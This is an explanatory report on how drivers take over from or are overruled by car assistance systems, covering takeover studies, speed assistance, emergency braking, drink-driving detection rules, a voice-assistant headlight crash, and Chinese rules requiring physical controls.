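Most of this research comes from simulators, where each takeover begins with a warning. On real roads, drivers using Level 2 assistance often take over without a warning because they dislike what the car is doing. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers. Each takeover has a 20-second clip that combines video of the road with data on speed, pedals, steering and the state of the assistance system. Wang and Zhou excluded cases where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206.

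In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The override worked as intended in these cases.

Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. A 40-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time to collision of four seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision reached a lower point in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. In cases where the driver braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Half of the conflicts were over within 2.1 seconds, but about a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

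A falling time to collision shows that the margin is getting thinner, but it doesn't prove that the driver has failed, because some of the fall comes from geometry. Wang and Zhou show that time to collision changes at a rate of −1 + sb/c², where s is the gap, c is the closing speed and b is how much harder the driver is braking than the vehicle ahead. In the example above, a driver who brakes 2 m/s² harder gets −1 + (40 × 2)/100, or −0.2, so time to collision is still falling. It begins to rise only when the difference in braking exceeds 2.5 m/s², yet a steady difference of just over 1.25 m/s² would be enough to avoid the crash.

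Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases by eye. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of those 323 cases, the vehicle was visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded data. The recordings can't show which component was at fault, or whether the factory system had the same wrong information, but a system that has not detected the vehicle ahead will not warn the driver about it.

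The drivers in this dataset may be unusual because they all had openpilot, an open-source assistance system that owners add to their cars, and used it either to drive or to record the factory system. The dataset also includes only takeovers, so it can't show how often drivers should have taken over and didn't.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash and China's new standard

In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric saloon crashed in China, killing three people. The OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* reports that the driver had taken control back from the assistance system seconds earlier. This entry in a database of AI incidents, which software generated from press reports, attributes the deaths to a malfunction or to a failure to manage the handover safely. The sequence of events alone doesn't establish either cause, because the summary would read the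 same if the warning came late, the driver responded slowly or nobody could have avoided the obstacle.

A driver can take over before a crash and still have no real chance of preventing it. At 120 km/h, the top speed limit on Chinese motorways, a car travels 33 metres per second, so a warning three seconds before an obstacle gives the driver about 100 metres to stop. Hard braking on a dry road stops a car from that speed in about 70 metres, so a driver who braked almost at once could avoid the crash. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds would have only about nine metres left to brake. This example is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the SU7 crash.

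China has since issued GB 47955-2026, a mandatory national standard for Level 2 assistance (combined steering and speed assistance) that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Work on it began in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), before the crash added to the pressure for stricter rules. The standard covers basic systems for a single lane, basic systems for several lanes, and navigation-assisted driving, which is the most capable type. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reported that 70% of new passenger cars in China came with Level 2 assistance in 2026. More than 30% had navigation-assisted driving.

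Like Regulation 171, the Chinese standard sets requirements for how the system communicates with the driver, and combines track tests, road tests and a review of the manufacturer's documents. How strict it is compared with the UN rules will depend on its warning times and steering forces, which neither Gasgoo nor Xinhua reports. It goes further than Regulation 171 in requiring manufacturers to address user training. Under Regulation 171, manufacturers must offer free information about the system and may not mislead customers about what it can do, but UNECE concedes that no regulator can guarantee that drivers will study or understand this information.

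### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Training partly addresses a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants where operators watched automatic equipment from control rooms. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only what they understand well enough to specify. This leaves the operator, whom they considered too unreliable for the routine work, to do the difficult work and watch for failures.

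A person who monitors an automated system is badly placed to take over from it. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may take over like a beginner. Operators therefore need more training as the automation improves, because they get less practice. Takeovers also tend to come when the process is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. The operator must first find out what state the process is in, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.

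UNECE writes in Regulation 171 that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less over time. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, makes the same point in its objection to the hands-off rules, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), where it calls supervision "a task for which humans are notoriously ill-suited". A camera can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, but UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems can't directly detect a wandering mind.

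Motorists' basic skills should fade more slowly than plant operators' because most motorists still drive by hand in towns and on minor roads. But they have no shift supervisor and usually no special training, and they get seconds to take over where a plant operator may have minutes. Takeover experiments typically last minutes or hours, so they can show lapses of attention but not whether years of assisted driving make people worse at handling emergencies.

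### Measuring meaningful human control

A driver who is legally responsible for a car but barely involved in driving it has control only in a weak sense. Philosophers and engineers use the term "meaningful human control" for a stronger kind, in which people keep control of an automated system, and responsibility for it, even while it acts by itself. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to follow the reasons of the people concerned. For example, if the driver wants to leave plenty of room for a cyclist, the car should do so. The tracing condition requires that at least one human can be held responsible for what the system does.

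Earlier work had turned these conditions into four practical properties:

- The system has clear limits, moral as well as technical, on where it may act, and stays within them.
- The human and the system have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
- The human has enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
- At least one human is linked to the system's actions and is aware of being responsible for them.

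George and colleagues tried to measure the last three. They put 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car held 50 km/h on a two-way country road, and the driver could only steer. In each run, the driver had to overtake slower traffic. At one point in every automated run, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them, and would hit them unless the driver intervened.

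The drivers tried two ways of sharing steering with the automation. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, so the driver feels the automation's steering through the wheel. In traded control, the automation steers alone until the driver turns the wheel with more than a slight force. It then stops steering and resumes after the driver has let go for a second. After each run, drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10.

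Drivers reacted much earlier to the failure under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and kept a somewhat larger margin from the motorcyclist. This supports the idea that a driver who is already steering has less to catch up on. The comparison isn't perfect, however, because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in each mode.

The ratings were harder to interpret. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, but the data confirmed only one, that drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the automation pushed against each other. Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report more control. If this result holds up, drivers' reports of feeling in control are a poor measure of their actual control.

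In written comments to George and colleagues, drivers said they liked being able to override the car easily and disliked forces that worked against them. They also felt less responsible because of ordinary features of motorway driving, such as monotonous roads, light traffic and having nothing to do with their hands. The study used 24 young volunteers from one university community, who had no pedals and knew in advance that the car might fail, so the researchers treat the results as a trial of the method rather than as findings about drivers in general.

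### Keep drivers engaged, or stop relying on them

Some people conclude that drivers should stay physically involved, because a driver with their hands on the wheel has less to do, physically and mentally, to take over than one who has been sitting back. George and colleagues recommend making intervention effortless and letting the driver feel what the car is about to do. In January 2026, Norway's representative on the UNECE working party welcomed stricter driver monitoring, but worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system would bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

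Driver engagement is hard to enforce because sensors and cameras can detect a hand on the wheel and eyes on the road, but not whether the driver is paying attention. Constant reminders may also annoy drivers into looking for ways around them. Keeping the driver busy removes much of the convenience that buyers pay for.

Others conclude that the driver should not be the backup. ETSC's automation specialist, Frank Mütze, called it "a recipe for disaster" to have someone monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second, while remaining fully responsible in law. Regulation 157 partly removes that burden. The driver gets a request to take over, and the car stops if the driver doesn't respond. But this requires far more of the car, which must handle every situation on its permitted roads, including its own failures. The safe stop may also leave it standing in a live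 motorway lane.

The evidence supports using a driver as backup under fairly narrow conditions: the system detects that it needs help, gives about ten seconds' notice, and can stop the car by itself if the driver is slow to take over. The evidence gives much less support to hands-free assistance that relies on the driver to catch what the system has missed. The driver then gets no warning, and measured takeover times don't include the time needed to notice the problem because they start from a warning.

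The time a car gives the driver to take over also affects who gets the blame for a crash. Liang and colleagues point out that if the car gives too little time, the crash may be the result of its design as much as of the driver's behaviour. If it gives plenty, the maker can argue that the driver was negligent, and the driver can reply that they had learned not to hurry after years of early warnings.

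The UN's new Regulation 185 goes further towards removing the driver as a backup. The forum that adopted it in June 2026 also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which extends the approach to countries outside the approval system that includes Regulations 157 and 171. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described the rules as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

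Regulation 157 sets detailed numerical requirements for one kind of system, while the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's case that its system is safe. The manufacturer must run a safety management system and present a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The technical regulation also requires simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but described them as the start of a framework that will need refinement (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

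Drivers can be relieved of the duty to intervene without losing the power to override the car. A person in a Regulation 157 car may ignore the road for an hour and still take the wheel at any time. Only vehicles built without driver controls, such as some robotaxis, remove both the duty and the power.

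## Speed assistance, emergency braking and drink-driving detection: functions that overrule the driver

Unlike hands-free driving, speed assistance and automatic emergency braking are on by default. They act when the driver seems to be making a mistake. A US law calls for a third such function, which would keep a drunk person from driving. All three protect pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars as well as the driver, so switching one off also puts other people at risk.

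### How intelligent speed assistance works

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) warns a driver who is over the speed limit, or slows the car. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) made it compulsory in the EU, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021) contains the technical rules. Every new car sold in the EU has needed it since July 2024, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* by the RAC, a British motoring organisation. The UK requires it only in Northern Ireland, but the RAC would be surprised if carmakers removed it from cars sold in the rest of the country.

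To find the speed limit, the system uses a camera to read road signs, and may also use digital maps or signals from roadside equipment. It must recognise the limit within two seconds after the car passes a sign with a number on it, provided the sign was undamaged and in clear view for at least a second. Some signs have no number, such as those marking the start of a town, so the system must use the country's default limit. It may ignore limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or a trailer, and assume the most common case, so the display can keep showing the dry-weather limit when a lower one applies in rain. If the number is only a guess, the system must put a question mark beside it.

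The manufacturer chooses one of four kinds of feedback for a driver who exceeds the limit:

| Feedback | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then a sound | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 seconds | Sound lasts 5 seconds at most |
| Flashing light, then a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 seconds | Pedal signal lasts 12 seconds at most |
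| Stiffer accelerator pedal alone | Within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds at most |
| Speed control | Within 1.5 seconds | When the driver overrides it or switches it off |

At a steady speed, a driver just over the limit has six seconds before the sound starts, and a driver 30% over has three.

Only speed control works against the driver's pressure on the accelerator. It reduces engine power, and in cars and vans it may also brake gently, at no more than 3 m/s². ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* describes systems that cut engine power as the most effective and most appreciated.

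To override speed control, the driver presses the accelerator harder or further down. The RAC gives the example of a driver who overrides it for a burst of speed to get past a hazard. Manufacturers may not require drivers to floor the pedal, though a driver can choose that stricter setting. Speed control then stays suspended until, for example, the car drops back to the limit, the driver takes their foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds, or the limit falls. EU law requires every ISA system to let the driver exceed the limit, so none is a true speed limiter.

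The driver can also switch off the whole system, or just the warnings or speed control. Manufacturers may add a mute button that ends a single warning. A light stays on while the whole system is off, and switching the system back on must not take more actions than switching it off.

If a driver switches ISA off, it comes back on the next time the car starts. A manufacturer may have it come back on only if the driver's door has been opened, so that a driver who stalls at a junction doesn't have to switch it off again. The reset protects drivers who forget they switched ISA off and people who borrow the car without knowing its settings.

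In its comments on the draft rules, ETSC asked that switching off ISA require a sequence of actions, so that drivers would notice the difference between overriding it for a moment and switching it off for the whole journey. The final rules contain no such requirement. The European Cyclists' Federation (ECF) considered carmakers hostile to ISA and expected them to make it extremely easy to switch off.

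### How often ISA gets the limit wrong

To be approved, an ISA system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test drive on public roads, and for at least 80% on each of three road types. Measuring by distance makes the test easier to pass, because a car can cover many kilometres of motorway without the limit changing.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, drove three cars and measured how often each one's speed assistance system had the right limit, both over the whole distance and when the limit changed. It ignored delays of up to two seconds. The worst car, an MG ZS, was right for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The best, a BMW i5, scored 98.39% and 90.3%, Auto Express reported. The third car, a Tesla, struggled with LED signs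 and in the countryside, where its map data was poorer.

A system can score well by distance and still miss many changes of speed limit. Suppose a 100-kilometre drive has 20 changes of limit, and the system misses five of them for 1.8 kilometres each. It is wrong for nine kilometres, so it scores 91% by distance and passes that part of the test, but it misses a quarter of the changes.

Three cars are a small sample, although Thatcham says their systems represent 10% of those in new cars. The scores also combine two kinds of error. If the system reads the limit as lower than it is, it warns or slows a driver who is obeying the law. It can also read the limit as higher than it is and give no warning when the driver speeds. Only the first error is annoying, but the second may be more dangerous for a driver who relies on the display.

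Errors may also increase as cars age. Manufacturers must keep the system accurate for at least 14 years but provide free map updates for only seven. After that they can charge a reasonable fee, which some owners will presumably not pay.

### How often drivers switch it off

ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* reports that, of more than 500 German lorry drivers surveyed, 16% said they switched off speed assistance, 56% lane keeping assistance and 5% emergency braking. This may be because drivers switch off systems that interrupt them often and leave on those that rarely act. Training may also matter, because 32% had received no briefing on the systems and 45% had relied on informal instructions from colleagues.

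A survey by the British consumer organisation Which? found a much higher figure for emergency braking, 34%, and 32% for attention monitoring. Professional drivers in Germany and motorists in Britain differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Both surveys also depend on what drivers remember and are willing to admit.

Records from the cars would be better evidence. The European Commission made manufacturers report the share of driving time or distance with ISA switched off, and the share with the limit overridden. National authorities had to pass on the combined figures every six months for two years, starting in July 2024.

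Drivers seem less hostile to ISA than the arguments about it suggest. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, found that more than 60% of US drivers would accept audible and visual warnings, and about half would accept a car that slowed itself down. These figures, which appear in IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), show what people think they would accept before living with a system that misreads signs.

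The safety benefit comes from fairly small differences in speed. Suppose a child steps into the road 26 metres ahead of a car. A driver at 50 km/h who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 8 m/s², stops just in time. A driver at 60 km/h who reacts and brakes the same way hits the child at about 41 km/h. ISA prevents that collision only if the driver heeds the warning beforehand or leaves speed control on.

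### Emergency braking, with and without an off switch

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked, or adds force if the driver has braked too gently. Under EU law, the driver must be able to override it. Switching it off must take a sequence of actions and must not switch off another safety system at the same time. It comes back on at the next start. The driver must also be able to silence the warning sound easily without turning off the braking.

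US rules will be stricter. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2024) established FMVSS 127, a standard for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The car must respond to vehicles ahead at up to 145 km/h and to pedestrians at up to 73 km/h. In track tests, it must avoid contact, for instance with a stationary car approached at 80 km/h while the driver does nothing.

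The text of the standard, in the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, bars manufacturers from fitting a control that disables the braking, with these exceptions:

- Cars that belong to a police force may have a secure switch. Officers sometimes use their cars to disable a suspect's vehicle, or drive close together in an escort.
- The braking may go off when the driver selects "tow mode" or low-range four-wheel drive, a setting for slow off-road driving.
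- It may also go off when another system on the vehicle would interfere with it.

The braking must return at the next start, unless the driver left the car in low-range four-wheel drive.

Several carmakers and suppliers had asked NHTSA to adopt the approach in the UN's emergency braking regulation, which lets the driver switch the system off until the next start by taking at least two deliberate actions. They pointed out that sudden braking can make a trailer without its own brakes jackknife, and that car washes, snow chains and off-road tracks also cause problems. Hyundai's technical centre added that a switch would help in situations nobody had foreseen.

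NHTSA agreed about trailers and snowploughs, but wanted the car to detect them and disable emergency braking automatically. It wrote that nobody had explained why safety required a dedicated switch. Automatic detection works for situations that engineers can list in advance, but it does not deal with unforeseen ones, for which a manual override is most useful.

A carmakers' association also warned that drivers who wanted to turn off emergency braking might also turn off electronic stability control, because in some cars the two could go off together. NHTSA replied that manufacturers decide whether to link them, and that emergency braking would turn back on the next time the car started. The association still had a point, because a driver who can't find a switch for the braking alone may use one that turns off other systems too. Federal law prohibits manufacturers, dealers, rental companies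 and repair shops from knowingly disabling required safety equipment, but the ban does not cover owners.

NHTSA forecasts that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year through systems that meet the new tests. For existing systems, it cites IIHS estimates of a 50% reduction in front-to-rear crashes and a 25% to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes.

Meeting the standard at night is hard, and 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. NHTSA tested six 2023 models with a dummy moving along the car's path in darkness. Four met the requirement with high beams, but only one did with low beams.

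On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and giving small manufacturers until September 2032, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models had again shown problems at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for evidence on false braking and its dangers. The changes it announced do not include an off switch, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

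Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. But a car whose emergency braking works in daylight at low speed can still fail the new tests, so that figure doesn't show whether carmakers could meet the deadline. The group's better argument is that the 2024 rule had already given carmakers more than five years to comply.

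### The US law on drunk drivers

In 2021 Congress passed the HALT Drunk Driving Act as part of an infrastructure law. It directs NHTSA to write a standard for technology that passively monitors a driver's performance or blood alcohol and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects impairment. "Passively" means the driver does not have to blow into a tube. Drunk-driving crashes killed 11,904 people in the United States in 2024, more than 30% of all road deaths, according to Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026).

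The law calls for a detector inside the car, which is separate from any means of disabling a car remotely. Posts on social media call this technology a government "kill switch" and tell people to buy a car before 2027. The name is partly accurate, because a car with the technology could prevent its driver from driving it. But a kill switch is normally a control that somebody operates, and Consumer Reports safety expert Emily Thomas says no government-controlled switch exists.

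Carmakers do not have to install drink-driving detection yet because NHTSA has not issued the standard the law requires. The law set a deadline of 2024 and allowed an extension to 15 November 2027. NHTSA has told Congress that no system on the market both meets the law's requirements and is ready to go into cars. On drink-driving, the EU requires only that new vehicles make it easy to install an alcohol interlock, a breath tester that blocks the engine from starting.

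The main obstacle to drink-driving detection is accuracy. In February 2026 NHTSA warned Congress that even a detector that was right 99.9% of the time could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year, and that no technology came close to that level. A sober person who starts the car three times a day makes about 1,100 trips a year, so such a detector would wrongly stop them about once a year.

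Because most drivers are sober, even a detector that is 99.9% accurate could stop as many sober drivers as drunk ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one trip in a thousand has a drunk driver. In a million trips, the detector would catch 999 of the 1,000 drunk drivers, but it would also stop 999 of the 999,000 sober ones. Some of those sober drivers might be on the way to a hospital or leaving a violent home.

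NHTSA would also have to decide what "limit" means in a moving car. Preventing the car from starting leaves the driver at the kerb, but cutting the power on a motorway would create a new danger. A sober driver flagged as drunk would need a way to challenge the result, perhaps with a breath test.

### Who should have the last word

Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas named the unease about such functions in *Technology paternalism* (2006), a paper on everyday surroundings full of small computers. They asked how people can keep control in places that are supposed to be fully automated. Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good, as a parent does with a child. One of their examples is a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt, according to Nova (2008), in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*. Technology paternalism differs from the ordinary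 kind because a machine acts by itself and follows coded rules. Unlike a parent or a police officer, a program can make only the exceptions that its programmers foresaw.

*Technology Paternalism* (Pallas and Spiekermann, 2005), an earlier version of the paper, suggested remedies including a general "right for the last word", which would let people overrule their devices. A critic of ISA raises a similar worry in Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently*, objecting that the car will increasingly decide what its driver may do. Jack Cousens of the AA, another British motoring organisation, replied that ISA is only advisory and that the driver retains control.

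The argument is convincing for the seat belt, because the person who ignores the beep bears most of the risk. It is weaker for speeding, because a child in the road has not agreed to the driver's choice and cannot override it. A rule that slows the driver to protect the child is not paternalism in the usual sense. But Pallas and Spiekermann proposed giving users the last word as one way to reach "a reasonable balance of interests", which could include the interests of people outside the car.

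Risk to others is sometimes also a reason to let the driver overrule the system. A car that brakes hard for no reason can cause the car behind to hit it, and a driver who can't accelerate out of danger may endanger others too. Who should have control therefore depends on whether the driver or the system is more likely to be right at that moment, and on how bad each one's mistakes would be.

The driver can often see a speed limit sign that the system has misread, and remains legally responsible for obeying it. That supports an override through the accelerator, which works instantly and ends by itself, more than an off switch that lasts the whole journey. Emergency braking acts when a crash is imminent, often because the driver has not noticed the danger, so the driver's judgement is a poor guide at that point. With drink-driving detection, the driver's judgement is itself in doubt. A sober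 driver whom the detector has wrongly stopped has a strong case for overriding it, but a drunk driver, whose case is weak, will also claim to be sober.

The same reasoning helps explain why safety functions are on by default and hands-free driving is off. Emergency braking that is on without the driver's knowledge doesn't change the drive until a crash is imminent, whereas confusion about who is steering is dangerous immediately. Drivers also have a reason to switch on hands-free driving, because it spares them effort, but few would remember every morning to turn on a function that might help once in ten years.

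### False alarms and nuisance warnings

False alarms are the best practical argument for an off switch. A driver who hears a warning for the wrong limit several times a week learns to ignore even correct warnings, or switches the function off out of habit at every start and loses its protection, however well it did in an approval test. In the survey of German lorry drivers, 53% complained of frequent warnings, errors and interventions. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Thatcham considers the worst result in its test too poor for most drivers to accept and trust ISA.

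The usual reply is that regulators should reduce the false alarms and keep the function. Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani suggested to Auto Express that systems should have to identify 90% of speed-limit changes correctly, a standard only the BMW would have met. In *Intelligent Speed Assist Technology Safety Implementation*, a study for California, Machiani recommends investment in up-to-date speed-limit data and standards that make it clear to drivers how to override the system.

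FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false alarms in emergency braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two stationary cars. In either test, the car must not add braking that peaks at 0.25 g or more, about a quarter of the force of a full emergency stop. NHTSA concedes that these tests are only a minimum, but it can treat excessive false braking as a safety defect.

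Regulators can also make the warnings less irritating. To reduce annoyance, the EU limits how long each signal may last, and a stiffer pedal warns the driver without passengers hearing it. Some of the annoyance may also fade with use. In IIHS's *With the right mindset speed limiting technology can be liberating*, a commuter near Washington who drove with a speed limiter had worried about becoming a "rolling roadblock" but found the fear exaggerated. This is the experience of one person, who works for a road safety group.

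The reply works better for emergency braking than for ISA. Emergency braking rarely acts, and drivers who dislike it mostly object to faults that manufacturers already have strong reasons to fix. An ISA system that gets one limit change in four wrong will bother careful drivers on ordinary journeys. Until such systems improve, those drivers have good reason to want an off switch, and having ISA come back on at each start is a reasonable condition for giving them one.

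## The headlights a voice assistant switched off, and rules requiring physical controls in cars

Speed assistance and emergency braking overrule the driver by design. Software can also overrule the driver by mistake, when it misunderstands a request. This happened on a Chinese motorway in February 2026, the same month the government proposed that cars keep physical controls for their most important functions.

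### A request to turn off the reading lights

The car was a Z20, an electric SUV from Lynk & Co, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) dates the crash to 25 February. Together with Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) and Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, it gives this sequence:

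1. On a motorway at night, the driver used a voice command to turn off the reading lights, the small lamps inside the cabin.
2. The software misinterpreted the command and switched off the headlights. (Accounts differ on whether the reading lights went out too.)
3. The driver tried to get the headlights back on, without success.
4. The car hit the guardrail on the right-hand side of the road.
5. The next day Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co executive, apologised on the social network Weibo and announced an over-the-air update, a software change sent to the cars through the network. Since then, drivers can switch off the headlights only manually while the car is moving.

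A dashcam recorded the crash. The people in the car seem to be talking normally just afterwards, according to Ismail, though it is unclear whether anyone was hurt.

The video and the apology leave little doubt that the voice command turned off the headlights, but it is less clear why the driver couldn't turn them back on. Global Times mentions failed attempts without specifying whether the driver tried by voice, on the touchscreen or with a switch.

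### Too much authority, and no quick way back

The first fault was that the voice assistant was allowed to turn off the headlights of a car moving in the dark. Speech recognition sometimes gets words wrong, so a designer has to assume that any command the assistant can send will eventually be sent at the wrong moment.

A microphone records a spoken request, one program turns the sound into words, another works out which function the words refer to, and a command goes to the computer that controls the lamps. A designer can put a check at any of these stages. After the crash, owners of other electric cars tried similar commands, and their cars mostly refused a direct request to turn off the headlights. On some models a vaguer request about all the lights worked, Ismail writes, citing the news site CnEVPost. This suggests that those cars block particular phrases, which works only for phrases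 that somebody has thought of. A check in the lamp computer would be more robust, because it would ignore any "off" command from the assistant while the car was moving, however the request was worded.

The second fault was that the driver had no quick way to undo the mistake. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 28 metres per second, and the driver needs three seconds to speak a command and wait for the response. The car covers 83 metres in the dark, or 167 metres if the driver has to repeat the command. (This example does not use the Z20's actual speed.) With a knob or stalk in a familiar place, the driver doesn't have to wait for software to interpret a sentence.

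Lynk & Co's update deals with the first fault but, as Mu Jun described it, not the second. If the headlights go out for another reason, such as a mistaken touch, the driver still has to find a way to turn them on. "Manually" could also include using a touchscreen, since tapping an icon is manual.

The company had the update ready within about a day, which reassured some owners. Others told Global Times that such a flaw "should never have occurred". Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, defended the maker, calling the crash a growing pain of a new technology rather than a failure of product quality. But Zhang also expects voice recognition to need another five to ten years, or longer, to mature, and if that is right, there is good reason not to let it control headlights until then.

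### What the revision of GB 4094 would require

GB 4094 is China's mandatory standard for the symbols on car controls, indicators and warning lights. The current version dates from 2016. The revision adds requirements for the controls themselves, and Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) puts the number of functions that would need a dedicated physical control at 19. heise's *Chinese government demands buttons and switches for important functions* and Roepel (2026), in *China Is Ditching Touchscreens For Essential Controls In New Cars*, between them name these:

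- turn signals, hazard lights and other lighting
- the horn
- gear selection
- windscreen wipers and defrosting
- windows
- driver assistance
- the emergency call system
- a power-off control, which heise describes as a shutdown button for electric cars

The physical control for driver assistance activates the combined steering and speed systems, according to *New national standard proposes to increase relevant requirements* (2026), a notice of the public consultation. GB 47955-2026 will regulate the systems themselves from January 2027.

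Each control would have to measure at least one centimetre, heise reports. Roepel adds that the draft includes requirements for feedback and that drivers should be able to work the controls without looking. With feedback, a driver who presses a control by feel can know that the press has worked without checking a display.

The right size and a click don't guarantee a good control, as the stop button on the Lexus ES 350 showed. A physical control can also be a software switch, and if it depends on the same computer as the touchscreen, both will fail when that computer does. The requirements that heise and Roepel describe cover the part the driver touches, not the wiring behind it.

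### Draft or law, and from when

Some reports treat the revision as settled. Electrek's *China is bringing buttons back to cars, ending trend led by Tesla* says that China "will require" the buttons. AutoBuzz's *China says enough with touchscreens, mandates physical buttons from 2027* says that the ministry had finalised a "regulatory draft", an ambiguous phrase that may have caused some of the confusion. IGARR's *China* (2026), from an institute that tracks car regulation, had listed the revision as a draft in March. Internet Info Agency still called it a draft in August, as did Roepel in September. The later reports are the better guide, so the revision is probably still a proposal.

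The reported start dates range over a year:

| Source | Reported start |
|---|---|
| AutoTechInsight's *China plans to mandate physical controls for specific vehicle functions* | 1 July 2026 |
| newmobility.news' *China redifines rules* (2026) | 1 January 2027 |
| Table.Media's *Instead of car displays* (2026), heise and Roepel | 1 July 2027 |

The first date passed while the standard was still a draft. The second is the start date of China's new standard for door handles, so newmobility.news may have confused the two standards. That leaves 1 July 2027 as the proposed date for newly manufactured vehicles. IGARR notes that the draft has a chapter on a transition period, so some models may get more time.

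### Two more Chinese drafts

On 10 October 2026 four Chinese ministries and agencies published a broader draft on how carmakers design and test new features. Makers would have to test what it calls "virtual controls" (touch-sensitive and pressure-sensitive buttons) for reliable response, resistance to accidental touches and clear feedback. Lights, wipers and defrosting could have virtual controls only if they had physical ones as well. Controls for emergency braking, escaping the car and cutting power to the drive system would have to be physical and conspicuously marked, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *多部门拟规范汽车采用虚拟操纵件替代传统物理按键的产品* (2026).

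Conspicuous marking would help drivers who, like the borrowers of the Lexus, don't know how the car's power control works.

China's draft rules would require carmakers to submit more technical detail for new models from 1 January 2027, and to add the missing material for already approved models by 1 July 2027, according to Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026). Carmakers would also have to analyse in advance how an innovative design might fail in extreme conditions. The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers supports the draft.

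Pressure on testing time is one reason for these rules. Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026) reports that some Chinese carmakers have cut development from several years to about 18 months and have tried for 12. Wang Xianbin of Gasgoo's research institute said that when a project is still late after every other cut, "the only knife left to use is on verification". The draft would require at least 30,000 kilometres of reliability testing and at least a year of testing in heat and cold. Neither test would necessarily reveal that an assistant confuses two kinds of lamp. Finding this mistake requires trying many phrasings of the same request. The part of the draft on analysing possible failures is more relevant to this problem.

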